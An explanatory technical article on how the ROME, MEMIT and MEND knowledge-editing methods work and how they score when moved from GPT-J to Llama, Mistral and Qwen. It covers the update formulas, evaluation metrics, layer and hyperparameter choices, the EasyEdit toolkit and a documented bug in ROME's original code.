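# How ROME, MEMIT and MEND perform on Llama, Mistral and other open models of 7B to 70B parameters

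## What are the editing methods, and how is an edit scored?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained language model answers about particular facts by altering the model itself, without retraining it from scratch. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its knowledge is stored implicitly in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so there is no separate record of each fact to correct. Retraining on corrected text is slow and expensive. Training briefly on just the corrected sentence takes little compute but tends to overfit, so that the model learns the sentence but either fails on a rewording or gives the new answer to unrelated questions.

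Between 2021 and 2023, groups at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere proposed more targeted methods. Three of them, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, became common points of comparison. ROME's inventors worked mainly on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, or weights), but GPT-J (6 billion) is the only model used in the original papers on all three methods. Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen differ from those models in internal layout and training, so a method tuned on GPT-J may not work on them unchanged. Other researchers have since rerun the methods on these models to test this.

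### What counts as an edit

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) describes an edit as an input paired with a desired output that the model does not yet give. The edit succeeds if the edited model gives that output for that input, and it should not affect performance on anything else. For facts, the pair usually expresses a subject, a relation and an object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Michael Jordan (subject), who plays (relation) basketball (object). If an edit changes the object to baseball, the model should complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", give the same answer when the question is reworded, and still say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball.

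Results depend heavily on the number and order of edits. In single editing, the researcher makes one edit on a fresh model, tests it, and undoes it before trying the next. Batch editing writes many facts in one update. Sequential editing applies one update after another to the same model without undoing the earlier ones.

GPT-J became the usual test model partly for practical reasons. It was openly available from 2021, and the MEMIT experiments on it fit on one 48 GB graphics card, while those on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter relative, needed at least two. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose it for *Editing Large Language Models* because earlier work had mostly shown success on models below one billion parameters, and they wanted a larger model that generates text. Once several papers had reported GPT-J results, papers on new methods more or less had to include them too.

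Tests on GPT-J may overstate how well the editing methods work on other models. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that MEMIT, when editing a single layer, could successfully edit batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B. A footnote in the paper says that GPT-J seems easier to edit than other models and is therefore not the best one for judging success. Yao and colleagues listed Llama among the architectures on which the methods had not been tried. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, still ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and only a smaller one, with ROME alone, on Llama-2-7B.

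### ROME: one fact in one matrix

GPT-J and the later open models are all transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the token by itself. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first expands the vector and the second projects it back down. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use a gated MLP, which has an extra projection before the down-projecting matrix. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the down-projecting matrix, W, in a single layer.

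Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose where to edit using an experiment they called causal tracing, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it could complete correctly, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. Restoring the state at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points of that probability. At that token, the MLP blocks accounted for 6.6 points of recovery and attention for 1.6. The researchers inferred that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's whole name.

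An edit then takes three steps.

1. Find the key. The researcher runs the model on the subject's name and records the vector entering W at the name's last token. Since that vector shifts with whatever text comes before the name, ROME averages it over about twenty short random prefixes. The average is the key, k.
2. Optimise a value. With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector which, if W returned it at that token, would make the model state the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "{subject} is a" close to what it was, so that a university moved to another city remains a university. The result is the value, v.
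3. Change the matrix. A formula gives the smallest disturbance to W that makes it return v for k.

The third step treats W as an associative memory, which receives keys and returns values. The new matrix W + Δ must satisfy (W + Δ)k = v exactly, and among all the matrices that do so ROME takes the one that least changes the outputs for ordinary keys, measured by total squared error. What counts as ordinary comes from the key covariance matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over some 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text. Setting the derivative of the error to zero under the constraint gives Δ = ΛkᵀC⁻¹ for some vector Λ, and the requirement that k map to v then fixes Λ. The outcome is

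Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The bracket on the left is the difference between the output the matrix should return and the one it returns now. The rest is a row vector that determines how much the edit changes the output for a given input. The bracket is a column vector, so multiplying it by the row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The edit therefore moves every output along the same line, by a distance that depends on the input.

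A two-dimensional example shows what C contributes. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), so that ordinary keys are on average four times as large (in squared length) along the first axis as along the second. Take k = (1, 1) and v = (2, 0). W currently maps k to (1, 1), so the gap is (1, −1). The product kᵀC⁻¹ is (0.25, 1), and dividing it by the denominator, 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, gives the row vector (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the gap by this row vector gives a Δ with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.8). The new matrix, W + Δ, maps k to (2, 0), which is v.

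The edit also changes the outputs for other inputs. The output for (1, 0), which lies along the common direction, moves by (0.2, −0.2), a distance of about 0.28. The output for (0, 1), along the rare direction, moves by (0.8, −0.8), or about 1.13, which is four times as far. If the formula ignored C, both outputs would move by 0.71. The total squared change, weighted by how common each direction is, is 1.6 with C and 2.5 without it. ROME therefore concentrates the damage in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, but it can't eliminate the damage, and how well it protects other inputs depends on the quality of the sample used to estimate C.

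Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying where models store facts, not for large-scale updating. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

Repeating ROME thousands of times means thousands of exact constraints imposed in turn on one matrix, each computed with no regard for the ones before. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) instead writes the whole batch at once, and relaxes the demand that every key return exactly its value. It minimises a sum of two squared errors, one over the new facts and one over the ordinary keys, with a weight λ on the second. If the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and the columns of V their values, then

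Δ = (V − WK) Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

For one fact, this is the ROME update scaled down. In the example above, with λ = 1, the output for (1, 1) moves five-ninths of the way to its target, to about (1.56, 0.44). With λ = 0.1 it moves 93 per cent of the way. A larger λ preserves existing associations better but weakens the edit. MEMIT uses λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. Because C is an average, λC has the weight of 15,000 ordinary keys. In the MEMIT experiments, raising λ steadily improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization, and the combined score peaked near λ = 10,000.

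MEMIT also differs from ROME by spreading each edit over a range of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first optimises the hidden vector that the top layer of the range should produce at the subject's last token. It then updates the layers in order, starting with the lowest. The update to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector. Changing one layer changes the input to all later ones, so MEMIT reruns the model before updating layer 4, this time aiming for a fifth of the change still needed. It continues this way up to layer 8, whose update is meant to supply the remainder.

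Gupta and colleagues argue that these are two separable ideas that earlier work had treated as one. When they restricted both methods to a single layer of GPT-J and made one edit at a time, using a stabilised variant of ROME, both methods reached a combined score of 92.3. They also derived a batched form of ROME, named EMMET, which showed that a method with an exact constraint can still make edits in batches. ROME and MEMIT therefore differ in how strictly they enforce the new facts and where they make the changes. EMMET and AlphaEdit, a later related method, keep the same basic approach.

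### MEND: a network that learns to edit

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) edits a model without assuming where it stores facts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, start from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would change each weight to make the new answer more likely. Applying that gradient directly causes overfitting, so they train a hypernetwork to turn it into an update that overfits less. The hypernetwork is a small separate network that outputs changes to the edited model's weights.

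A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many to feed through a small network. For a single token, however, the gradient is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. MEND takes in u and δ, 20,000 numbers in all, and returns altered versions ũ and δ̃. It then sums δ̃ũᵀ over the tokens of the prompt, multiplies the sum by a learned step size α, and subtracts the result from the weight matrix W. In GPT-J, MEND edits the MLP matrices of the last three layers, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit early-to-middle layers.

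MEND trains its hypernetwork on a set of example edits. At each step, it applies one edit and computes two losses on the edited model: how improbable the new answer is for a paraphrase of the prompt, and how much the model's predictions have changed on an unrelated input. It then updates the hypernetwork to reduce a weighted sum of the two, so the training examples determine what kind of editing the hypernetwork learns. *PropMEND* (2025) identifies the structure of these losses as a major limitation and extends MEND, aiming to make the edited model reflect the consequences of an edit as well.

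MEND requires lengthy training but then edits faster than ROME or MEMIT. Yao and colleagues needed over seven hours and more than 60 GB of memory to train MEND for GPT-J on one dataset, after which ten edits took about half a second. On the same hardware, ten edits took well over two minutes with ROME and MEMIT, which also need C computed beforehand, and that can take hours or days. MEND's hypernetwork works only with the model it was trained for, so each new model requires new training. Software errors can also affect results. *CounterMoral* dropped MEND from its comparison after unexpectedly poor performance, which it attributed to a probable error in the shared library it was using.

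### Four scores and two datasets

Most later reruns follow Yao and colleagues' definitions of the scores, though the names vary from paper to paper. Each score is an average over test prompts. The table applies the definitions to one record from the CounterFact dataset, an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The portability question was added for illustration.

| Score | Other names | Test prompt | Wanted after the edit |
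|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | efficacy, edit success | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Generalization | generality, paraphrase score | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Locality | specificity, neighbourhood score | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | same answer as before |
| Portability | none in common use | In which country does Gazi University have its headquarters? | Scotland, or the United Kingdom |

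Portability is the newest of the four. Yao and colleagues added it because paraphrases often change little more than the wording. Their test has three parts: replacing the subject's name with an alias, asking for the relation in reverse, and asking a question that needs one further step of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should now answer that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not Dublin. After single edits on GPT-J, ROME answered 51 per cent of these further-step questions correctly, MEMIT 53 per cent and MEND 11 per cent. With an alias for the subject, ROME scored 37 per cent and MEMIT 28 per cent. An edit tied to the last token of one name does not reliably carry over to another name for the same thing.

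Papers compute locality in two ways. Yao and colleagues count how often the edited model gives the same output as the original model, right or wrong, so a harmless edit scores near 100. The MEMIT paper's zsRE tests count how often the edited model is correct on an unrelated fact. Unedited GPT-J gets only 27.0 per cent of those right, so a score of 26.6 after editing is close to perfect preservation. On Yao and colleagues' measure, the same score would mean that the edit had changed most of the unrelated outputs.

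Two datasets supply most of the prompts. In the older one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), each record holds a question with a short answer, a rephrasing of that question and an unrelated question. In the version that the ROME and MEMIT papers use, the answers are true. For example, the question in one record is what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned, and the requested answer is 1958. The unrelated question in that record is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, and only a very imprecise edit would be likely to change the model's answer to it. Meng and colleagues found zsRE's locality score insensitive to damage because an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects, which the unrelated questions don't test.

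CounterFact addresses this with 21,919 records, each requesting a false fact that the model initially considers unlikely, so that a success can't come from something the model already partly knew. Each record includes two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about subjects that share the old object. If an edit moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, for example, the neighbourhood prompts are about other institutions in Ankara, which a careless edit would also move to Glasgow. Evaluators also use free-text prompts to measure fluency, which is scored lower for repetitive text, and consistency with the new fact.

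### More probable is a weaker test than generated

In the original CounterFact experiments, an edit succeeds if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. Suppose that after the Gazi University edit the model gives Glasgow 3 per cent, Ankara 2 per cent and Istanbul 40 per cent. The edit counts as a success, even though the model would probably answer "Istanbul". The neighbourhood score checks whether the old object is more probable than the new one, so it also ignores all other answers.

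The zsRE tests are stricter and require the new answer to be the model's top prediction. Exact generation is the strictest test, in which the model writes its answer freely and the evaluator checks the text against the target. Many later evaluations use a less strict method called teacher forcing, which scores each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens supplied, so an early mistake doesn't affect the tokens that follow. Papers commonly report all of these results as efficacy or reliability, although a score of 99 per cent means rather different things under each method.

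### Where the methods stood on GPT-J

Early results on single edits were excellent. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with over 2,000 CounterFact records and found the new object more probable than the old in 99.9 per cent of cases on the edit prompt and 99.1 per cent on paraphrases. The neighbourhood score fell only from 83.0 to 78.9. MEND scored 97.4 on the edit prompt but just 53.6 on paraphrases and 53.9 on neighbours. The MEND paper had reported better figures for GPT-J, 88 per cent success with little harm to the model, but on a different task. The edited model had to continue a Wikipedia passage with a given ten-token string, which does little to test whether facts can be edited.

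The methods differed far more after many edits than after one. In the table, the single-edit figures come from Yao and colleagues and the figures for 10,000 edits come from the MEMIT paper, all for GPT-J on zsRE. The two groups used different set-ups, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

| Method | Single edit: reliability | Single edit: generalization | 10,000 edits: efficacy | 10,000 edits: paraphrase |
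|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2 | 94.9 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 87.2 | 96.7 | 89.7 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 97.7 | 19.4 | 18.6 |

Before any editing, GPT-J already answered 26.4 per cent of the 10,000 questions and 25.8 per cent of the paraphrases correctly. ROME and MEND therefore lowered its accuracy on the facts they were meant to insert. ROME also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent. Plain fine-tuning beat both, with 69.6 per cent efficacy. The comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage, because it had to apply its edits one after another while MEMIT made a single joint update. MEMIT's score of 96.7 comes from one large batch and does not show how the method would perform if the same 10,000 facts were added in successive smaller batches.

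On CounterFact, ROME held up through ten edits but was degrading by 32, while MEND was already declining at six. Mitchell and colleagues had seen a more gradual decline on BART-base (139 million parameters), where edit success fell from 98 per cent for one edit to 67 per cent for 125 at once.

The CounterFact results at 10,000 edits also show how the probability comparison can mislead. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report that ROME scored 50.2 on efficacy, 50.4 on paraphrases and 50.2 on neighbourhood, which is about what random guessing would score. Its consistency score was 3.3, down from 29.4 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning scored 99.4 on efficacy, ahead of MEMIT's 98.9, but its fluency fell to less than half the original, a sign of repetitive text. MEND kept a high neighbourhood score of 83.0 because it left almost everything unchanged, including the facts it was meant to edit. Only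 MEMIT combined high efficacy with a paraphrase score of 88.6 and normal fluency, though the neighbourhood score dropped from 83.5 to 73.7. On GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many parameters, MEMIT scored slightly lower on all three measures, with 97.2 on efficacy, 82.2 on paraphrases and 70.8 on neighbourhood.

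## What must change to run them on Llama, Mistral or Qwen?

The ROME and MEMIT formulas involve only a matrix, some keys and some values, so they apply to any transformer with a suitable matrix. The code around them depends much more on the model. To move a method from GPT-J to Llama, a researcher has to name the right matrix, find the subject's last token with a different tokenizer, choose a layer and reset several constants. MEND also needs a new hypernetwork. A mistake in one of these steps usually lowers the scores without stopping the program, so readers may blame the method or the model instead.

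### The matrix and its key

In GPT-J, the key comes from a single expanding matrix and a nonlinear function. A gated MLP instead has two expanding matrices, W_gate and W_up. It applies both to the token's vector x and multiplies the results entry by entry (⊙) before the down-projecting matrix, W_down:

output = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x].

SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. The key is now everything inside the square brackets, and W_down replaces W in the formulas. For example, if W_gate x is (2, −1) and W_up x is (3, 4), SiLU turns the first vector into about (1.76, −0.27). Multiplying that by the second vector, entry by entry, gives a key of about (5.28, −1.08).

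ROME's formula sets what a matrix returns, which suits W_down. The layer adds W_down's output directly to the token's vector, as GPT-J does with the output of W. ROME could not simply target W_gate or W_up instead, because the layer multiplies their outputs together (after passing W_gate's through SiLU) before they affect the token.

Each of the other models also needs its own key covariance matrix C, computed in another long run over Wikipedia text, because its keys differ from GPT-J's in length and distribution. Keys have 16,384 entries in GPT-J, 11,008 in Llama-2-7B, and 14,336 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-J's nonlinear function keeps entries from falling much below zero, whereas a gated key can have large entries of either sign.

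In software, switching to a different matrix only requires changing a name in a settings file. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit from Zhejiang University that many of the reruns use. Its example for GPT-J is `transformer.h.5.mlp.fc_out`. The counterpart for Llama in the widely used Hugging Face library is `model.layers.5.mlp.down_proj`. These names number layers from zero, as does the text below, so both refer to the sixth layer, although Wang and colleagues call it the fifth.

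### Finding the subject's last token

Each tokenizer splits names differently, so the code has to locate the subject's last token separately for each model.

The tokenizers of Llama and Mistral also put a special start marker before the text, unlike those of GPT-2 and GPT-J, and this can shift the token count. Suppose a tokenizer splits "The headquarters of" into three tokens and "Gazi University" into another three. With the start marker at position 0, the name ends at position 6. A routine that tokenizes the two pieces separately gets four tokens from each, because each piece receives its own marker, and so places the end of the name at position 7. It would then read the key at "is", the word after the name, without crashing.

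Spaces can cause a similar error. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a name may split differently on its own than in the middle of a sentence. The simplest safeguard is to decode the selected token and check that it ends the name.

### Which layer to edit

Choosing which layers to edit is less straightforward, and researchers disagree about it. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, ROME commonly edits layer 5 and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. Wang and colleagues say the layers in EasyEdit's settings are based on either evidence about where the model stores knowledge, as in the ROME work, or success rates in pilot experiments, as in the MEND work.

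In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested every layer of Llama-3-8B to find the best one to edit. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits at each layer, one at a time on a fresh model, with ROME and with MEMIT restricted to a single layer. They ranked the layers by the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and layer 1, the second from the bottom, was the best. At that layer, both methods scored 100 on efficacy and 98.1 on paraphrases. ROME scored 85.7 on neighbourhood and MEMIT 85.6, for combined scores of 94.2 and 94.1. Layer 1 was also the best on Llama-2-7B, which they tested only with MEMIT. Earlier work, which they attribute to Yao and colleagues, had chosen layer 5 for that model.

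Yoon and colleagues searched by trial for layers to edit, partly because causal tracing had turned out to be a poor guide. They cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun, who found that the layers causal tracing marks as important are not reliably the best ones to edit. Tracing finds where restoring a clean state brings back an existing answer, which is not necessarily where changing a matrix can produce a new one. A change in an early layer passes through all the later layers, so it may override a fact that the model normally retrieves in one of them.

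In a case study in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced a fact about the Japanese group SMAP (that it was created in Japan), a follow-up question that depends on that fact, and an unrelated fact about what type of group it is. All three traces pointed to around layer 5. The researchers concluded that tracing seems to locate the entity and not the particular fact. If so, agreement between tracing and the usual setting is only weak evidence that layer 5 is the best place to insert a fact.

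The search by Yoon and colleagues is the more direct evidence, but their scores compare only the probabilities of the new and old objects, so they don't show which layer gives the best generated answers or the best portability. They also ran MEMIT on only one layer at a time, so they didn't compare layer 1 with the usual practice of spreading the edit over layers 4 to 8. Even so, published results for ROME at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B may understate what the method can do on that model, and scores from papers that edit different layers are not directly comparable.

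### Lambda, the learning rate and the limit on the value

MEMIT's λ determines how strongly the update protects ordinary keys. Its effect depends on how much the keys of the new facts overlap with ordinary keys and with one another. That overlap varies with the layer and the model, so there is no reason to expect GPT-J's λ of 15,000 to suit Llama. Multiplying every key by the same factor does not change the effect of λ, because C and KKᵀ scale together.

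Yoon and colleagues tuned λ for batches of 1,024 edits at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. The table gives six of the nine values they list.

| λ | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |
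| 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 |

Above 50,000, other facts are better protected but edits are weaker, as expected. Between 10,000 and 50,000, however, all the scores rise. With too little protection, the update is probably so disruptive that it harms the facts it should insert. The best value in the table is more than three times the GPT-J setting, and Yoon and colleagues tested nothing between 10,000 and 50,000.

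The paper has two slips that could mislead anyone copying its settings. The text gives the chosen λ as 5e-4, while the table has 5 × 10⁴. The table also lists combined scores of 94.1 for λ = 1 and 94.2 for λ = 10, which would make them by far the best choices. But every score in those two rows matches the paper's single-edit results for MEMIT and ROME, so they are probably not results for batches of 1,024. EMMET's results support this, because MEMIT's update approaches EMMET's exact constraint as λ approaches zero, and EMMET scored only 74.2 with the same batch size.

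Two other settings control the search for the value vector in ROME and MEMIT. The first is the learning rate. Both methods use Adam, an optimiser whose first step changes each entry by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A token's vector has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the first step has a length of about 0.5 × √4096 = 32. That is a moderate change to a starting vector of length 100, but it is 16 times the length of a starting vector of length 2, and the result in that case may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

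The second is a cap on the value's total shift, which the code sets at a fixed multiple of the starting vector's length. If the multiple is 4 and the starting vector has length 2, the shift can be at most 8, so the first step in the example would hit the cap. The cap would then determine the strength of the edit more than the optimisation did. If the cap is too low, the new answer can remain improbable, but raising it allows stronger edits that disturb more of the model.

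Yoon and colleagues report tuning only λ. Token vectors generally grow longer from layer to layer, so a fixed learning rate results in relatively larger steps at layer 1 than at layer 5. The ranking of layers that Yoon and colleagues found could therefore also depend partly on the learning rate and other settings they don't report tuning.

### Retraining MEND's hypernetwork

MEND needs neither a subject token nor the covariance matrix C, and it can split the gradients of any matrix in a gated MLP. However, its hypernetwork has to be retrained for Llama, if only because the hypernetwork's input size must match the model's matrices.

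EasyEdit includes a training routine and a settings file for a 7B Llama. The user loads the zsRE training and validation sets, runs the trainer, and then enters the saved hypernetwork's path in the settings file for editing.

The training data also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained hypernetworks for Llama-2-7B-chat on one dataset and tested them on another. Their benchmark, KnowEdit, includes zsRE, a set of facts added to Wikidata after July 2022 (WikiData_recent), and a set of false facts about popular subjects (WikiData_counterfact). When the hypernetwork trained on zsRE was tested on WikiData_recent, 95.9 per cent of its edits succeeded, about the same as MEND's 95.8 in the main results, but locality was only 66.6, compared with 94.8. The hypernetwork trained on WikiData_recent kept a locality of 94.8 on WikiData_counterfact, but only 66.2 per cent of its edits succeeded, compared with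 80.0 in the main results.

Zhang and colleagues judge that the zsRE hypernetwork transfers better, and they attribute this to the size of its training set, which has 10,000 records compared with 570 in WikiData_recent. It does transfer better on edit success, but not on locality. A MEND score on Llama therefore depends on the hypernetwork's training set as well as the method and the model, and a paper needs to report all three.

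### EasyEdit and the Berkeley code

Most researchers reuse existing code for at least some of this work. Wang and colleagues built EasyEdit because the existing methods had separate code and different test set-ups, which made them hard to compare. The toolkit has five main parts. The Editor takes the prompts and new answers, and the Method computes the changed weights. Hparams stores the settings, including the model, the layers and the constants, while the Trainer handles extra networks such as MEND's. The Evaluate module scores reliability, generalization, locality, portability and fluency. Every method uses the same function to apply an edit, so a user can switch from ROME to MEMIT by changing the settings file. A separate option controls whether the program restores the original weights after each edit or keeps the change for sequential editing.

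By April 2024, the EasyEdit repository listed ROME, MEMIT and MEND as available for Llama, Mistral, Qwen and several other model families. Its developers claimed support for models from 1 to 65 billion parameters. But when EasyEdit first added Llama-3-8B that month, only ROME was available for that model. Mistral needed version 4.34.0 of Hugging Face's transformers library, and Llama-3-8B needed 4.40.0. The developers warn that results may vary slightly with the library version and the graphics card.

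The memory figures below come from the EasyEdit repository and the times from Wang and colleagues, both with the toolkit's own settings.

| Method | Memory, GPT-J | Memory, Llama-2-7B | Time for ten edits, 7B Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27 GB | 31 GB | 188 s |
| MEMIT | 31 GB | 33 GB | 169 s |
| MEND | 37 GB | 46 GB | 6 s |
| Fine-tuning | 55 GB | 60 GB | not listed |

ROME and MEMIT need only slightly more memory on a Llama model of about GPT-J's size than on GPT-J itself. The increase is larger for MEND. All four methods need more than the 24 GB of memory on a typical high-end consumer card. MEND's time in the table excludes training the hypernetwork.

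According to its news log, EasyEdit added EMMET in July 2024 and AlphaEdit in October 2024. Since March 2025, it has also offered an evaluation designed to be closer to real use than token-by-token teacher forcing. EasyEdit2, released in April 2025, steers a model's behaviour during text generation instead of changing weights to insert facts. ROME, MEMIT and MEND are in the original EasyEdit, which has gained more editing methods since then, including NAMET, a one-line modification of MEMIT.

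The main alternative for locate-then-edit methods is unified-model-editing, a code base from a group at UC Berkeley. Yoon and colleagues used it for their Llama-3 experiments with ROME, MEMIT and EMMET. It is narrower than EasyEdit, but it implements the three methods as versions of one objective, so a researcher can change the constraint while keeping the layer and the data fixed.

### Two different keys in ROME's code

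Shared code also spreads errors, and the most serious one was in ROME's original implementation. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse, which it defined as a perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Each of the three models tested collapsed after some CounterFact edits.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in ROME's mathematics and found nothing wrong. They then compared the code with the published formula. The formula uses the key k, averaged over random prefixes, throughout. The code used k in some places and k₀, the key from the prompt without any prefix, in others:

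Δ = (v − Wk₀) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀).

The denominator is a single number that divides the entire update, so a value near zero makes every entry of the update huge. In the correct formula it is kᵀC⁻¹k, a kind of squared length, which is near zero only if k is tiny. With two different keys it measures their overlap, which can be near zero even for long vectors if they are nearly perpendicular after C⁻¹ reweights them.

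The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect. W is the identity matrix, C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1) and v = (2, 0). Suppose the key without a prefix is k₀ = (1, −0.2). The row vector kᵀC⁻¹ is still (0.25, 1), but the denominator is now 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 instead of 1.25. The update has rows (5, 20) and (1, 4). It sends k₀ to (2, 0), so the edit succeeds on the bare prompt. But the output for (0, 1) moves by 20.4 instead of 1.13, and the output for (1, 0) by 5.1 instead of 0.28. Both changes are eighteen times as large as they should be. The same subject after a prefix, with key (1, 1), now produces (26, 6) instead of (2, 0).

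Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and measured it in models. They compared edits known to cause collapse with 1,000 ordinary CounterFact edits. For both the original code and a version that uses k throughout, the table gives the average size of the denominator and the highest perplexity after any of the edits known to cause collapse.

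| Model | Denominator, ordinary edits | Denominator, collapse edits | Perplexity before editing | Worst, original code | Worst, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The error was harmless for most facts because the two keys were usually similar. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that caused collapse had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. Without a prefix, such a subject is the first token the model reads, and in these models first tokens have keys unlike those of later tokens. Adding a prefix makes the subject an ordinary later token. Yang and colleagues suspect that first tokens differ because they can attend only to themselves. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other, first tokens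 looked normal.

The tokenizer strongly affects whether an edit makes a model collapse. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse on the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because their tokenizers always put a start marker in the first position. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, all three models collapsed. Qwen's tokenizers normally add no start marker, so Qwen may lack this protection, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

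Llama-2-7B collapsed on a different set of edits, just 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records, all with subjects that end in a full stop. The same edits left Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B almost unharmed, and Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. These 21 records hardly affect an average over single edits, but in sequential editing one is enough to ruin everything after it. A random sequence of 1,000 CounterFact edits has a better than 60 per cent chance of including at least one.

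Gupta and colleagues named their corrected version r-ROME. Over 5,000 separate edits on GPT-J, it raised the combined score from 89.3 to 92.2, mainly because the neighbourhood score rose from 75.8 to 80.6. On GPT-2 XL, the combined score hardly changed (89.4 before, 89.2 after). When they made the same 5,000 edits in sequence on GPT-J, r-ROME raised the combined score much more, from 57.5 to 80.2. The MEMIT paper tested ROME before this correction, so ROME's near-random results there after 10,000 edits may reflect the faulty code as well as the method's limits.

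The corrected update protects the model, but it doesn't make the difficult edits succeed. On the collapse edits, Yang and colleagues measured efficacy of only 5 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 31 per cent for GPT-J and 19 per cent for Llama-2-7B, whereas ordinary edits typically exceed 90 per cent. Efficacy is low because the new matrix responds to the prefixed key, but the test prompt has no prefix. Adding a random prefix at test time raised efficacy to 100 per cent on the two GPT models and 91 per cent on Llama-2-7B, but generalization stayed at 33 per cent or below. This supports the diagnosis, but it isn't a practical fix because users won't add random prefixes to their questions.

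The EasyEdit repository lists ROME and r-ROME as separate methods. A paper that reports "ROME" on Llama without naming the version may therefore have used the faulty code.

### What EasyEdit's corrections changed

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues revised their study's main results after fixing computational bugs in EasyEdit's ROME and MEMIT and optimising AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The table compares Llama-2-7B scores from an early-2024 copy of the EasyEdit documentation with those from the revised study. Other changes to EasyEdit between those dates may account for part of the difference.

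| Method | Dataset | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | WikiData_recent | 85.1 → 97.2 | 37.5 → 55.3 | 66.2 → 54.8 |
| ROME | zsRE | 96.6 → 96.8 | 52.2 → 52.6 | 27.1 → 53.7 |
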